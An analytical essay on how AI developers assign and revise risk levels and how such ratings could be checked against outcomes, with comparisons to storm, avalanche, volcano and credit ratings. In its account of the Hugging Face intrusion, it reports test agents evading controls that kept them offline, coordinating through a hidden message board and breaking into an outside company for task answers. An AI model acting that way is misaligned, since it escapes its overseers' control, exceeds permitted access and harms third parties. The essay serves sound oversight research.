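AI developers are more often tempted to rate a model too low than too high, because a higher level brings more burdens. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, though the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to that decision. Underestimating a model can also cause harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated what the model could do.

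A high rating can also help sales, particularly to security teams that want the most capable model they can get. Whether it helps or hurts the developer overall probably depends on timing. It hurts most when the developer's safeguards aren't ready and the rating would delay a release. Once they are ready, as OpenAI's were by September, a high rating is less of a burden and still brings the same publicity.

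### Who decides, and who may look

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leaders appoint the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which the leaders can renew. The leaders can also act without the group's advice, although the board can reverse their decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that one should expect OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants. That may be too cynical, but under the formal rules only the board could prevent it.

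It is also unclear how far one team applies the levels across all three areas. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI denies this, but says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Specialists probably judge evidence in their own fields better than a general team would, but "High" could mean different things in different areas unless somebody compares their decisions.

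Anthropic's staff draft its risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, normally see the decision afterwards. But they must approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

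Google DeepMind also decides internally. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it named several company councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

Outside reviewers' freedom to publish varies. METR reviewed gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI asked it to remove one passage, which compared what a published paper and a confidential draft said about the criteria for High. METR removed the passage, disclosed the removal, and said its conclusions hadn't changed. OpenAI's intervention seems mild, but the passage concerned the issue on which METR was criticising the company.

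OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on site at OpenAI to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should make claims about safeguards more credible, but the announced remit doesn't include assigning capability levels. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised independent audits of the ratings, but the 2025 version leaves outside testing of capabilities to the company's discretion.

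Anthropic's written terms are more generous. Reviewers see everything in a risk report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information, but they may criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review. At least 200 employees also see the full report. However, an outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the public version omits important information and a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has changed the definition of that threshold twice in 2026.

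### Three rewordings in four months

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternative conditions. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was that AI progress was running at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. For the second, it also had to be plausible that automation explained much of the doubling and that the trend could lead to further acceleration. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes to reflect what it had originally meant.

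In July, Anthropic made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and further acceleration must be "likely" rather than just possible.

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose AI progress averaged 5 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and its fastest sustained pace was 6. Progress is now 8 points a year with AI's help and would be 4 without it. AI can't yet replace the whole research staff, and the other conditions hold.

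| Version | Pace that must double | Rate needed | Is 8 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The average for 2018 to 2024 | 10 | No |
| April | The pace expected now without AI's help | 8 | Yes |
| July | Both that pace and the fastest earlier one | 12 | No |

Anthropic gives a similar case as its reason for the July change. In that case, AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't meet the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, because a steady trend may simply continue.

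In May, Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new version covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit. It also describes the team as well-resourced, for instance with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

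The required help is therefore greater than before, but the required harm is smaller, since a weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic says the change better matches the threat it worries about. Readers can't assume that its ratings for novel weapons from before and after May measure the same risk.

### Correction or moving target?

Anthropic made both changes to the research threshold after admitting in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed it. A sceptic would say that the company moved the threshold as its models approached it. The July change also moved the point at which outside review could become compulsory and the point at which Anthropic promised to delay development in some circumstances if it had a clear lead.

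The timing of an earlier change looks worse. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it six months earlier.

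The 2026 changes are easier to defend. The April version was looser than the February one in the example above, which would be a strange choice for a company trying to avoid its own threshold. Anthropic also publishes every version with the reason for each change, and the July reason addresses a real ambiguity. The changes therefore seem somewhat more likely to be honest corrections than attempts to avoid the threshold. The best way to settle the matter would be to compare how Anthropic's existing models would have been rated under the old and new wordings, but its changelog doesn't show this.

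OpenAI will face the same question when it finishes rewriting its framework. According to Constantin, the company said the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suits the systems it is building. That may well be true, but the company reached this conclusion just as a model was approaching the highest level.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

A related problem comes from the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the clause because OpenAI would have to announce the change, but doubts that OpenAI would keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival.

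However, staying more protective than a rival means little if the rival has almost no safeguards. If a company published the weights of a model rated High, anyone could remove its protections, and OpenAI could remain more protective with very weak safeguards of its own. The only serious restraint would be OpenAI's own judgment that relaxing its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Several companies could each conclude that about a small relaxation, even if together the relaxations added a lot of risk.

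OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models outside this clause, whenever it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could make its decisions easier to follow by stating with each rating whether a competitor's model influenced the decision.

### Worked cases and second opinions

Raters need examples of what belongs in each level and of what falls just short. For OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, one example could be a model that breaks into a fully protected browser and an operating system without a person suggesting how. The rating guide would specify whether two such products count as "many" under the level's definition, and whether the answer changes if the model needs an expert to choose the target. The manual for the nuclear event scale contains worked examples of this kind.

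Developers can also use examples to test the raters. Two people or teams should rate the same evidence without seeing each other's answers, and the developer should publish how often they agree. A company releases few models a year, but the raters can also rate evidence from older models with the names removed. At least one rater should be from outside the company. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic set a partial precedent by testing each other's released models for misaligned behaviour, though they didn't assign them risk levels.

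In an invented test, two raters each read 50 files of evidence.

| | Rater B: Below High | Rater B: High | Rater B: Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: Below High | 26 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| Rater A: High | 2 | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Rater A: Critical | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 7 | 50 |

They agree on 26 + 10 + 4 = 40 files, or 80 percent. But they would agree on some files even if they assigned levels at random in the same proportions. The chance that both would choose Below High is 30/50 × 28/50, or 33.6 percent. For High it is 15/50 × 15/50, or 9 percent, and for Critical 5/50 × 7/50, or 1.4 percent. Their total chance of agreeing on a file would therefore be 44 percent.

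Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but these labels are arbitrary, and a rating that can halt a company's work arguably needs higher agreement.

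Simple agreement rates can be high just because raters rarely use one of the levels. Kappa corrects for this by accounting for agreement expected by chance. Suppose both raters put 2 of the 50 files at High and the other 48 below it, but they pick different files for High. They agree on 46 files, or 92 percent. Chance alone would give 92.3 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad. A weighted version gives partial credit when the raters are only one level apart. Every disagreement in the table is by one level, and giving each one half credit raises kappa to 0.71.

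The table is more useful than either figure for deciding what to fix. At least one rater chose Critical for eight files, but both chose it for only four, so the definition of Critical probably needs more worked cases. Rater B gave the higher level in seven of the ten disagreements. This could easily be chance, but if the pattern continued over many more files, it would be a bias like those of the Alpine centres.

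### Going up, coming down and starting again

A single cut-off can make a rating flip back and forth. Suppose the High rating starts at a score of 50, and a model's scores on repeated tests have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model whose true score is 50 would fall below the cut-off and lose the rating in half of retests. If the developer lowered the rating only for a score below 40, the model would lose it in about 2 percent of retests.

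Raters should need stronger justification for the rating they are tempted to give. On the American terrorism scale, the temptation was to keep the level high, and the 2009 task force proposed its 15-day rule to make that harder. An AI developer usually gains from a lower rating, so one credible demonstration should be enough to raise the level. Lowering it should require both new evidence that the first rating was wrong, such as two independent test results well below the cut-off, and the agreement of someone outside the company.

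There should still be a way to lower a rating, or the developer will have even less reason to pay for a study that might correct a precautionary one.

Developers should handle changes to a level's definition separately from changes to a model's rating. METR suggests that developers share any update to their concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running tests that depend on it. That would prevent a company from choosing the cut-off after seeing the score. The company should also re-rate its existing models under the new definition and publish both the old and new ratings.

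| Model (invented) | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Released last year | Below High | Below High |
| On sale now | High | High |
| In testing | High | Below High |

In this case, the change affects only the model the company is about to release. There may be a good reason for that, but the company should have to give it. It should also apply the old definition to that model until an outside reviewer accepts the new one. If no ratings had changed, readers could have taken the rewording as a clarification and kept comparing new ratings with old ones.

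## Checking ratings against what happened

Raters who apply the same definitions in the same way can still all be wrong. To find out, someone has to keep the ratings and later compare them with what happened.

### Calibration and discrimination

A scale can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. It is well calibrated if harm follows each level at the rate stated or implied for that level. It discriminates well if more harm follows the higher levels than the lower ones.

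In an invented example, two services rate the same 1,000 cases, and harm later occurs in 74 of them. The services assign the same levels but state different chances of harm.

| Level | Cases | Followed by harm | Observed frequency | Scale A states | Scale B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 14 | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

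The two scales discriminate equally well, but only Scale A is calibrated. The people who run Scale B can fix it by changing the stated percentages. A Scale C that put all 1,000 cases on one level and stated a 7.4 percent chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't separate riskier cases from safer ones, and changing the percentage wouldn't fix that.

Discrimination is how often a case that ended in harm had a higher level than a case that didn't. Across all such pairs in this table, counting ties as half, the result is 82 percent. Assigning levels at random would give 50 percent.

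The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, covers both qualities at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Scale A scores 0.056, Scale C 0.069 and Scale B 0.084. Scale B ranks the cases well but scores worst because its percentages are so far off.

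Most AI risk levels don't state a probability, so outsiders can check whether more harm follows a High rating than the rating below it, but not whether harm follows a High rating as often as the developer expected.

### Storms and avalanches

American severe-storm outlooks are among the easiest warnings to check because forecasters base them on the probability of a defined event. Until 2026, a 5 percent chance of a tornado within 25 miles made the risk "slight", 10 percent "enhanced", 30 percent "moderate" and 45 percent "high". Lower probabilities were enough for "moderate" and "high" if forecasters expected strong tornadoes. When a 5 percent forecast is right, 19 out of 20 places in the area see no tornado nearby, so a quiet day in one town is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy.

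In 2018 Gregory Herman, Erik Nielsen and Russ Schumacher compared eight years of same-day outlooks with the storms that followed. They divided the contiguous United States into squares 80 kilometres wide, which gave more than three million pairs of forecasts and outcomes, though neighbouring squares often share a storm. Overall, the outlooks beat forecasts based on long-run averages. They did best for damaging wind and worst for tornadoes. For the most violent events the order reversed, and forecasts of extreme wind had almost no skill.

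The calibration results depended on how the researchers read the maps. Forecasters draw lines at fixed probabilities, so researchers could read the forecast for a town between the 5 and 10 percent lines as 5 percent or as something in between. This problem is worse for AI risk levels. If "High" could mean anything from 5 to 60 percent, almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

Avalanche levels have no stated probabilities, but the Swiss have good data on whether higher levels are more dangerous. The country's avalanche institute gives these rough figures:

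| Level | Share of the winter | Share of avalanche deaths | Deaths relative to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| 2 (moderate) | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| 3 (considerable) | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 4 (high) | A few days | 10% | Much higher |

On these figures, about seven times as many people die on a day at level 3 as on a day at level 1. This ratio understates the difference in danger, because fewer people go out at level 3 and those who do often choose gentler slopes. In 2021 Kurt Winkler and colleagues allowed for this by comparing accidents with backcountry skiers' GPS tracks. They estimated that the risk to a skier roughly quadruples from one level to the next, which would make level 3 about sixteen times as dangerous as level 1.

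AI developers would need data similar to those GPS tracks. A flagship model with hundreds of millions of users will probably be used in more crimes than a specialist model with a few thousand, even if the specialist model is far more dangerous per user. Developers know how many people use each model and for how long, so they could publish incidents per million hours of use.

### Volcanoes

Volcanic alert levels have a poorer record. In a 2014 study of alerts from 1990 to 2013, Annie Winson and colleagues found that in crises that ended in an eruption, the level beforehand had accurately reflected the hazard only 19 percent of the time.

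Some eruptions give scientists very little warning. Japan's Mount Ontake was at level 1 of 5, labelled "normal", when it erupted in September 2014 and left 63 hikers dead or missing. Officials later replaced the label with a reminder that the volcano is active.

In other cases it is hard to say whether the level was wrong. New Zealand's Whakaari volcano (White Island) was at level 2 of 5 when it erupted in December 2019 and killed 22 people. The country reserves levels 3 to 5 for eruptions already under way, so level 2 was the highest that scientists could have assigned beforehand. The scale described the volcano's current activity, though tourists probably wanted a forecast.

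Indonesian officials raised Mount Agung in Bali to the highest alert level on September 22, 2017, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. They lowered the level on October 29, and the volcano began erupting on November 21. The officials hadn't stated a period for the September alert, so a reviewer could reasonably count it as correct by allowing two months for an eruption, or as a false alarm by allowing only one.

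AI ratings also lack a predicted outcome and a date. OpenAI's High level in biology describes help that a model could give novices, but not what anyone should expect to see in the world as a result, or by when.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, have the longest record of ratings that can be checked against outcomes. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909. W. Braddock Hickman later studied American corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943 and found that about 6 percent of those in each of the top two grades eventually defaulted, compared with 42 percent of those below the fourth grade. The grades worked well overall, but investors learned nothing about default risk from the distinction between the top two.

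Standard & Poor's (S&P) publishes a yearly table of its ratings against later defaults. Its averages since 1981 are roughly as follows.

| Rating | Companies that defaulted within a year |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0% |
| AA | 0.02% |
| A | 0.05% |
| BBB | 0.15% |
| BB | 0.6% |
| B | 3% |
| CCC and below | 27% |

Defaults become more common with each step down the credit rating scale. When one company in a random pair defaults within the year and the other doesn't, the defaulter has the worse rating about 91 percent of the time.

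Calibration is harder to judge, because the ratings aren't tied to specific probabilities and defaults depend on the economy. About 1 percent of companies rated below BBB defaulted in 2007, and about 10 percent did in 2009. In both years, an investor could rely on a company rated B being riskier than one rated BB, but couldn't infer a particular chance of default from either rating.

The agencies used the same letters for securities built from pools of home loans, and many of these ratings proved badly wrong. Nate Silver writes in *The Signal and the Noise* that S&P gave AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations, a complex type of these securities, a 0.12 percent chance of default over five years. About 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted share. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities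 it had rated AAA in 2006.

The credit rating agencies' models for mortgage securities relied on years of rising house prices and underestimated how many homeowners would default together. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the ratings. But many investors trusted AAA ratings because of their good record with companies, which was no evidence about mortgages. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on its good record of rating chatbots when it applies the same levels to large groups of AI agents that work together.

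### Warnings that prevent the harm

In June 1991 Philippine volcanologists raised Mount Pinatubo to its highest alert level, and officials evacuated tens of thousands of people before the main eruption. Comparing alert levels with deaths would make that warning look exaggerated, because the evacuation reduced the death toll, while comparing them with eruptions would show that the warning was right. Where people act on warnings, evaluators should therefore compare the levels with the dangerous event itself and count the harm separately.

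For AI, the safeguards that a level triggers can even make a higher-risk level look safer than a lower one. In this invented example, criminals try 1,000 times to misuse models at each level.

| Level | Success without safeguards | Attempts that safeguards stop | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 2% | None | 20 |
| High | 10% | 90% | 10 |

Someone who counted only attacks would conclude that the High models were half as dangerous. The developer can prevent this mistake by publishing how many attempts its safeguards blocked, and by continuing to test the model without those safeguards.

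Monitoring can distort the comparison in the other direction. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra with tools, so it will notice misbehaviour in Astra that it would have missed in an older model. When a developer starts monitoring its highest-rated models more closely, their recorded incidents will probably rise even if their behaviour stays the same.

### What a quiet record proves

The harms that AI developers worry about most are so rare that a scale can go years without a single one to check against. A quiet record still sets an upper limit on the risk. As with empty levels, the chance of seeing no cases is only about 5 percent when three were expected. After *n* model-years without a disaster, the highest yearly chance of disaster per model, *p*, that still fits the record reasonably well is therefore about:

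*p* = 3 / *n*

Three hundred model-years without a disaster show only that the yearly rate is probably below 1 percent. If 30 such models were in use, a 1 percent rate for each would mean a 26 percent chance of at least one disaster a year. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without a disaster.

OpenAI has rated seven releases High or Critical in cybersecurity since February 2026. Even if all seven have stayed in use, they total only about three model-years of use, which gives an upper limit of about one disaster per model per year. The rate was already known to be lower than that, so the limit adds no information. The models rated Critical account for less than half a model-year of the total.

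The formula also assumes that the model-years are independent. Models from one company share much of their training and many of their safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. The true limit is probably weaker than the one the formula gives.

### Outcomes that AI developers can use now

Developers don't have to wait for disasters, because several more common outcomes can show whether a rating was right.

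| Outcome | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documented misuse | Whether people use the capability to do harm | Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used |
| Incidents in testing | Whether a model does something its rating implied it couldn't | Testers often switch off safeguards that customers would face |
| Near misses | How often safeguards fail | Companies decide what to count |
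| Trials of people working with and without a model | Whether the model helps as much as the level implies | Trials are slow and their results often ambiguous |
| Later re-testing with better methods | Whether the first tests underestimated the model | Developers have little reason to pay for it |

Re-testing is probably the most useful of these, because it gives a result for every rating without anyone having to be hurt. Suppose a developer re-tests ten models a year after rating them below High, using the best methods then available, and finds that three should have been rated High. Outsiders would learn that its "below High" ratings had been wrong about 30 percent of the time, and could take that into account when judging the next one. If none of the ten ratings changed, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, but that is a far tighter limit than the record of disasters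 can give.

Counting near misses also produces data faster. If there were one serious intrusion for every 50 times an agent escaped its controls, counting escapes would give 50 times as many events. Escapes are a good substitute for serious intrusions only if that ratio is similar at every risk level. It may not be, since a stronger model that escapes can probably do more damage.

To check its safeguard ratings, a developer could count the severe jailbreaks that outsiders find within six months of a release. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed grades, which Ferreira described in November, would make those counts easier to compare between companies.

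### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21 and said it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model. A week later, it said the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

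OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) attributes most of the activity to that prototype. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. AI agents stuck on these tasks got around the controls meant to keep them offline and left messages for one another. From July 10 they used Hugging Face accounts and then broke into the company's systems in search of answers. They took limited private data, but the intrusion didn't improve their scores. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents had not been told to target Hugging Face.

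Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20.

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The managers in charge of the response didn't know the board existed, and the tests resumed. A log of near misses would have had three entries before the agents reached Hugging Face, and someone reading them together might have stopped the tests.

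Sol had a High rating in cybersecurity at the time. High includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, so the intrusion fits that level. It arguably also fits Critical, since the agents planned a new attack themselves and used previously unknown flaws. That depends partly on whether Hugging Face counts as a "hardened" target and partly on how much of the work Sol did. OpenAI says the prototype led the intrusion, and that Sol agents repeated one of its attacks and copied some private test data.

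On August 7, OpenAI still listed Sol as High, which seems reasonable, and said that Astra had played no part in the intrusion. The prototype was not rated Critical during the test, because Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that rating. But the incident is fairly strong evidence that the prototype was close to the Critical threshold or above it.

OpenAI also concluded that the agents could do far more by sharing discoveries than any one of them could alone. A rating from tests of one agent at a time may therefore be right for a single agent but too low for a large group. The definition of a level should state how many agents the testers ran and whether those agents could communicate.

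### Incidents set against ratings

The table compares five notable incidents from 2025 and 2026 with the ratings in force at the time.

| Date | Incident | Rating at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT while planning | OpenAI's recent chat models were Low or Medium for weapons, a category that left out ordinary explosives |
| Summer 2025 | A criminal used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms | Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyberattacks |
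| September 2025 | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a few | The same |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' chats | Anthropic considered its stronger models protected at ASL-3 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity, and the prototype had no Critical rating |

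Five cases can't show whether AI levels are calibrated. They are also a biased sample, because the public knows about most of them only through the companies' own announcements. Anthropic accounts for three of the five, which may reflect how hard it searches for such cases and how much it publishes more than how dangerous its models are. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's rules.

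None of the five came near the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI defines as severe harm. They can therefore test what the ratings implied about capabilities and safeguards, but not about disasters.

Even so, a single case can disprove a definite claim. If a developer says a model can't do something and the model then does it, the claim was wrong, no matter how many months had passed without incident. The failed filters are the clearest example, because Anthropic's claim to have those protections was untrue for the contractors' chats.

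In the first three cases, the developer had no level for the harm that occurred, so no rating was wrong. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, although two of the cases involved its coding tool. Before refining its cut-offs, a developer should list the incidents of the past two years and check that each one fits a category on its scale.

### A government scale tested in six months

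*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the American proposal for a common hazard scale, says the scale's levels should "be tested against real incidents" and published within six months. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, produced the proposal, and Targeted News Service carried his announcement on November 17, 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

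The plan is a short outline that doesn't say what the test would involve. It could mean working out which level each model in a known incident would have had under the draft definitions. Officials could certainly do that in six months. They would learn whether the definitions cover the harms that have occurred, and whether two agencies reading the same file choose the same level.

Six months is far too short if the test is meant to show that higher levels bring more harm. Suppose models at one level cause four times as many incidents as equally used models at the level below. Officials would need about 20 incidents to have an 80 percent chance of showing even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard. With five, they would have only a one-in-three chance. The incidents would also have to be of the same kind, since officials can learn little about levels for biological weapons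 from a ransom attack. There will hopefully never be enough incidents involving weapons of mass destruction to test those levels this way.

Officials might also write the levels to fit the incidents and then test them on the same incidents, a test the scale is bound to pass. They could avoid this by drafting the levels using only the 2025 cases and testing them on the 2026 cases.

Kelly's plan would put federal examiners inside the leading AI companies with full access to their models. The plan could eventually improve the scale more than the six-month test, because examiners could collect near misses that companies don't announce. They might have recorded events like the June 27 alert at OpenAI.

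Advocacy groups had asked for much of this before Kelly's announcement. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in urging the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. Their letter also called for mandatory independent audits but didn't propose a scale of levels.

A bill in the House of Representatives leaves more to developers. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says large developers would have to publish a framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, subject to federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly independent audit. They would also have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under another proposal, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. This reporting rule would complement Kelly's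 approach by giving the agencies the incidents they need to test their levels against, provided that it covered near misses and recorded each model's level at the time.

### The minimum record

Developers could start keeping a usable record without any new law. For each rating they would publish the date, the level, the events they expect, the period in which they expect them and, later, the result. Here is an invented entry for a model with a High rating in cybersecurity:

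| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | March 1, 2027 |
| Level | High, under the January 2027 definition |
| Predicted events | Outside testers break into a well-defended system with the model: 60%. Outsiders find a severe jailbreak: 20%. Re-testing moves the model to Critical: 10% |
| Period | Until March 1, 2028, with about 50 million users |
| Later result | Yes. No. No |

The Brier score for this entry is the average of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which is 0.07. A developer that gave every event a 50 percent chance would score 0.25.

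The predicted events should be fairly common, so that the record grows quickly. A company that issues eight ratings a year with five predictions each would have 40 results after the first year. If it had given each event a 20 percent chance, about 8 of the 40 should happen, and anything from 3 to 13 would be unremarkable. If 20 happened, outsiders would know that the company had badly underestimated its models. Related predictions tend to come true together, so the company would need more than 40 results to be sure.

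Developers should also include honest estimates for the disasters they most want to prevent. These disasters will probably never happen often enough to check the estimates, but a company with a good record on common events has earned some trust on rare ones. That trust should be limited, since S&P's ratings were reliable for company bonds but not for mortgage securities.

A developer that grades its own predictions will be tempted to interpret borderline events in its favour. Someone outside the company should therefore enter the results, using criteria the developer published with the rating. The developer should also leave every old entry online, including those for models it has withdrawn, because removing failed predictions would make its ratings look more accurate than they were.
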